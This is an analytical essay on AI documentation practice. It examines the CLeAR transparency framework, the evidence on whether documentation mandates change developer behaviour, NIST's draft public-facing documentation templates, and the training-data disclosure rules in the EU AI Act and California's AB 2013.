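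Better models will probably raise the scores, but they can't extract information that the papers omit. On average, the papers covered only 64% of the fields, and fewer than a quarter gave the data collection period. More than 90% mentioned limitations, whereas Rondina and colleagues found that only 2% of download pages listed uses to avoid. The two studies covered different datasets and questions, and most of the answers for the papers are unchecked. Still, the gap suggests that many warnings already exist in papers, and software could copy them to the download pages.

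### Three documents tested against all four principles

In the talk on the framework, Chmielinski applied the four principles to a data card from Hugging Face, a model card for Google's Gemini and a Data Nutrition Label:

| | Hugging Face data card | Google Gemini model card | Data Nutrition Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable | Standard format across the site, but voluntary | Standard across Google's models, but the PDF format limits comparison | Standard layout, but may lose details specific to a field |
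| Legible | Limited information, for technical readers | Suits people who work on ethics and safety | Suits general practitioners and researchers |
| Actionable | Gives the licence and citation, but no guidance on use | Useful for planning safety tests, less so for practitioners | Gives clear guidance on uses and limitations |
| Robust | Stays with the dataset, but has no update dates or contact | Has dates and a contact, but every update needs a new PDF | Has dates and a contact, but is separate from the dataset |

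The published summary of the talk has one tick for each document: the data card for Comparable, the Gemini card for Legible and the Data Nutrition Label for Actionable. None has a tick for Robust. Chmielinski runs the Data Nutrition Project and so had an interest in the label doing well, but pointed out two of its faults.

The ratings follow no scoring rule, so another reviewer could reach different ones. For example, the Gemini card gets a tick for Legible because it suits a specialist audience, but the data card also suits specialists and gets none. CLeAR judges legibility by the intended reader, so the data card may be legible to engineers. Its lack of information is more of a problem for the Actionable rating.

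Because the label is separate from its dataset, someone who gets the data from another site may never see the warnings. Croissant could remedy this, since its records can include fields from other vocabularies. The Data Nutrition Project could define fields for its warnings and place them in the dataset's Croissant record. Anyone who downloads the record with the data would then see the warnings, if their software displays them.

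## What the report asks of developers and policymakers

Chmielinski and colleagues give five tips to the people who write documentation:

- Look at past work. Existing formats show good habits, such as listing a document's authors so that readers know whose expertise went into it. Teams may still have to adapt them.
- Be realistic. A team can document a new system while building it, but an old system that contains many models is very hard to document afterwards.
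- Start early and revise often. The record should begin with the design and grow at each technical milestone.
- Consider the audience. Engineers need far more technical depth than the general public.
- Document regardless of size. A small dataset or a simple rule-based program can also be biased and do serious harm.

Documenting everything may not be realistic. A company with 500 old models and two people to document them, for example, has to choose where to begin. The paper recommends a standard method for setting priorities but doesn't supply one. It lists potential harm as one factor to consider, so a model that helps decide loans should probably be documented before one that sorts holiday photos.

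The Shorenstein Center's *Summary of the CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (2024) has five recommendations, which address policymakers as well:

- Recognise that documentation matters for datasets, models and AI systems alike.
- Cover the whole lifecycle, starting with the idea for a product rather than its launch.
- Treat risk and impact assessments as a complement to other documentation.
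- Use disclosure requirements to influence what developers do.
- Give documentation enough staff, skills and support from senior managers.

The summary is milder than the full paper, whose abstract calls for mandatory documentation in the creation, use and sale of datasets, models and AI systems. The summary says only that policymakers can require disclosure "at certain times and for certain audiences".

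### Recording decisions as well as specifications

Suppose a company decides to build a tool for screening job applicants. Under CLeAR, the record would start with the reason for building it and continue through the choice of data and model, testing, release and monitoring. If the team notes in the first month that most past applicants in its data were men, it can look for other data then, instead of having to rebuild the model after release, when the tool may already have rejected qualified women.

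Chmielinski and colleagues also want documentation to be context-aware, meaning that it covers motives, decisions and the people consulted as well as technical specifications. A specification for the screening tool might list "years of continuous employment" as an input, and a context-aware record would also include why the team chose it, whom they asked, and whether anyone pointed out that it penalises people who took time off to raise children. Some of this knowledge has to come from outside the team. The paper's example is Local Contexts, an initiative through which Indigenous communities help write the cultural information that accompanies a dataset.

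Impact assessments identify threats and weaknesses, as risk assessments do, but also consider what these could mean for the people affected. Teams usually write them before development, whereas a datasheet or model card describes something that already exists.

Impact assessments and documentation can improve each other. If an impact assessment of the screening tool identified career breaks as a risk, the team would test for it and report the result in the model card. If the test showed a large gap, the team would have to revise the assessment. Chmielinski and colleagues add that risk-based rules, such as those in Canada and the EU, use assessments to place a system in a risk class, which often determines what documentation it needs.

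### The case for mandatory documentation

Chmielinski and colleagues do not set out their case for a mandate as a formal argument. It can be reconstructed as follows:

1. Outsiders need information about datasets, models and AI systems that they cannot get by themselves.
2. Developers can record this information best while they are building.
3. Too few developers will do so voluntarily.
4. A legal requirement would change what developers do.
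5. The benefits would exceed the costs.

The paper argues that AI systems need documentation because models often fail silently, appearing to work normally even on data very unlike the data they learned from. A hospital therefore can't tell just by running a cancer detector that it is unsuitable for the hospital's patients. People harmed by a system also need to know who was responsible for what. The paper warns that information goes missing when teams leave all the documentation until the end. IBM's experience of writing FactSheets for finished models supports this.

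The paper offers less support for the claim that voluntary documentation is inadequate. It says that most training datasets for large language models have poor documentation or none, and that documentation tends to lapse without organisational support. Later evidence adds support, such as Rondina and colleagues' finding that dataset pages rarely list uses to avoid.

The paper mostly asserts that requirements change behaviour. It mentions industries such as food, drugs and electronics, where standard procedures enforce product quality, but doesn't examine whether AI is similar enough for the comparison to hold. It also discusses benefits and costs, but assumes that the benefits are greater without estimating either.

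Even if all five premises are true, a mandate would not be enough to hold companies to account. Chmielinski and colleagues call documentation "necessary but not sufficient" because someone must also review the record and have the power to act on it. If a review finds a serious problem, they suggest having people make the system's decisions or taking it offline until the developer fixes the fault.

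### Do requirements change behaviour?

The most useful evidence on this comes from *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), a review of 37 proposed documentation methods and 21 empirical studies for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties organisation. Winecoff and Bogen identified four ways documentation might help: it could inform the people who use a dataset or model, help teams work together, prompt developers to think about ethics, and improve development practices in general.

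Organisations seem more likely to write documentation when they are required to. They rarely make it a priority unless a regulation or a client demands it, and staff often think it counts little towards promotion. Similarly, Chile's compulsory food label reached far more products than New Zealand's voluntary one.

Winecoff and Bogen found that people who are short of time copy text from other systems, leave questions blank or record only what they need themselves. Some developers misunderstand bias and wrongly write that it isn't relevant to their work. A law that required more documents without giving staff more time could produce more poor ones. The case for a mandate therefore depends on the summary's recommendation on staff and skills.

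There is even less evidence that documentation leads to better systems. In one study in the review, a researcher gave 23 practitioners a scenario and a dataset, some with documentation and some without. Those with documentation were more likely to notice ethical problems unprompted. The others often noticed them when the researcher pressed them, and both groups struggled to plan what to do. Another study found that business demands largely determined how a company documented its data. The staff knew that identity is complex, but the company still sorted people into fixed racial categories.

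The fourth premise therefore combines a well-supported claim with a doubtful one. A requirement will probably lead to more documentation, but it may not lead to safer or fairer products. In the talk on CLeAR, Chmielinski claimed that teams make better choices throughout a project when they know they must document it. This is plausible, but Winecoff and Bogen describe the direct evidence for better governance as limited. Only eight of the 37 methods they reviewed came with empirical evidence. A research-paper version of their CDT review (2024) includes CLeAR among the 37 and lists the framework's evaluation as "None". The review is not completely independent of CLeAR, since Winecoff and Bogen thank Emily McReynolds, who co-wrote the framework, for feedback.

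The review reports that in early trials of one detailed format for datasets, people took two to three hours to fill in the form, not counting the time to gather the information. For a company with 1,000 datasets, that comes to 2,000 to 3,000 hours, or more than a year's work for one person. That time is easy to justify if the data are used for cancer detectors or loan decisions, but hard to justify for a student's class project, and the paper's call for a mandate makes no exception for either. A requirement that depended on risk would be easier to defend. Winecoff and Bogen advise organisations to start with a short, accurate core and add to it when readers need more, which would also suit a small company facing a new law.

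### NIST's voluntary templates

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, is developing a voluntary documentation standard. The draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), covers documentation that an organisation intends to release to the public, including non-experts. NIST invited comments until 16 September 2026 for a revision that may be the final one. It then plans to submit the text to a standards organisation, where it will probably change again.

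Much of the guidance resembles CLeAR. It advises organisations to write clearly for their audience, follow established formats, start early, keep documents current and provide enough staff. It also discusses how these aims can conflict. For example, a very detailed document is hard to keep up to date.

The actual requirements are much lighter. An organisation can claim to follow either the base template, which is meant to suit every situation, or a "profile", which adds more specific fields and rules. The draft includes a default profile for datasets and another for models. For datasets, the two levels compare like this:

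| Information | Base template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|
| Details that identify the dataset | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Recommended if the dataset has a defined task |
| Contents and origin | Recommended | Required, though naming the sources is only recommended |
| Licence | Optional | Required if outsiders can access the data under set terms |
| Personal information known to be in the data | No separate field | Required |
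| Uses to avoid | Optional, as part of intended use | Optional |
| Version of the documentation | No separate field | Required |

A page containing only the name "City Housing Records, version 3" could meet the base template. It would lack the three items that CLeAR expects for datasets: intended use, source and licence. The default profile is much closer to CLeAR, but it still doesn't require a list of uses to avoid. Anyone may write a stricter profile. A group of hospitals, for example, could require test results for each age group, which would provide the domain-specific rules that CLeAR calls for but doesn't supply.

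The rules on updating are also mostly advisory. Documentation that an organisation presents as current should match the latest version of the dataset or model, and a document that includes post-release information should show when it was last updated. A list of changes is optional, even in the default profiles.

The draft differs most from CLeAR on impact assessments. The default dataset profile requires an analysis of risks and impacts only if someone has already publicly documented harm and traced it to that dataset or a similar one. For models, the profile only recommends one in the same circumstances. Chmielinski and colleagues want developers to think about harm before they build, when it is easiest to prevent.

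### Pressure from business and civil society

NIST's earlier plan, the *Extended Outline* (2025), had asked reviewers what the templates should require. Richards (2025) replied for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group. The Chamber supported voluntary standards and asked for less prescriptive wording. It wanted NIST to leave out the types of algorithm, a model's number of parameters (a measure of its size) and its hyperparameters (the settings that control training), because these could be sensitive. It also warned that documenting training data in detail could breach licences and contracts and expose companies to lawsuits.

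Omitting the three technical items would do little harm to most of CLeAR's intended readers. A hospital can judge a cancer detector from its test results without knowing its training settings, though a researcher trying to reproduce the model would need them. The objection to documenting training data is more troubling. Some contracts do require secrecy, but a company might also withhold details for fear of being sued over data it had no right to use, and customers would want to know about that. A company can often describe its sources in general terms without breaching such a contract.

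The 2026 draft is the closest thing to a reply. It still mentions all three technical items but requires none of them, and it allows a general description when a developer can't list every source. This is close to what the Chamber wanted, but the comments may not have led to it, since the earlier outline already aimed for flexible templates.

According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, CDT criticised NIST for covering datasets and models but not whole AI systems, because many serious risks come from how components interact. For example, a screening model might rank applicants fairly, but the website around it might show recruiters only the first ten names. CDT suggested that NIST at least make systems a focus of future work. The 2026 draft leaves systems to future work, on the grounds that documentation practices for them are less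 mature.

Templates for whole systems do exist. In *TechOps*, Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) created separate templates for data, models and applications, and tried the application template on a construction-site safety system that uses live video and sensors. This weakens the case for leaving systems out altogether, though one trial doesn't prove that the template would suit every system.

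### What the law already requires

The condensed write-up of Chmielinski's talk states that "AI training data has no disclosure requirements or regulations", which is no longer true in the EU or California.

The EU AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training data. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the origin of the data, the main data collections and any other sources, according to Lucaj and colleagues.

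The Act also requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. According to Lucaj and colleagues, this includes the system's purpose, design, use of data, test results, risk management and plans for monitoring after release. The documentation is closer to the full record that CLeAR recommends, but it is mainly for the authorities that check compliance, so the public may never see it.

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the data are under copyright, whether they contain personal information and when they were collected. Developers must also provide a summary when they release a substantial modification, which partly meets CLeAR's Robust principle. The law sets no standard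 layout, so the summaries will be harder to compare than those that follow the EU template.

Chmielinski's statement is still partly right, because neither law requires a label on every dataset. Amazon's hiring tool, an example from the same talk, scored résumés rather than generating content, so a similar tool today would fall outside the California law. In the EU it would count as high-risk, but its maker would not have to publish a summary of the résumés it was trained on. Neither law's public summary has to list the data's known limitations or the uses to avoid, so the laws do more to reveal where data came from than to help someone decide whether to rely on the result.

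### Citation, resemblance and influence

Citations of CLeAR in later work don't mean that anyone has adopted it. Lucaj and colleagues cite a 2024 work by Chmielinski and colleagues, evidently the CLeAR paper, as one of six sources for the general point that documentation supports transparency, accountability and legal compliance. When they explain what their TechOps data template builds on, they cite the two papers on the Dataset Nutrition Label instead. There is therefore better evidence that the label influenced TechOps than that CLeAR's four principles did.

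CDT's review also uses CLeAR as one of several sources for points such as the value of standard formats for comparison. The NIST draft never mentions CLeAR, though it leaves its bibliography blank until the final version. Its advice is similar to CLeAR's, but could easily have come from older work that both draw on. Amironesei, for instance, had already helped write Healthsheet, a 2022 documentation format for health data.

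CADE reports that CDT praised NIST's outline for addressing "context-aware documentation", a term CLeAR also uses but with a different meaning. CADE explains it as adapting documentation to its readers, the organisation's goals and the stage of development. In CLeAR, it means recording why developers made their choices and whom they consulted.
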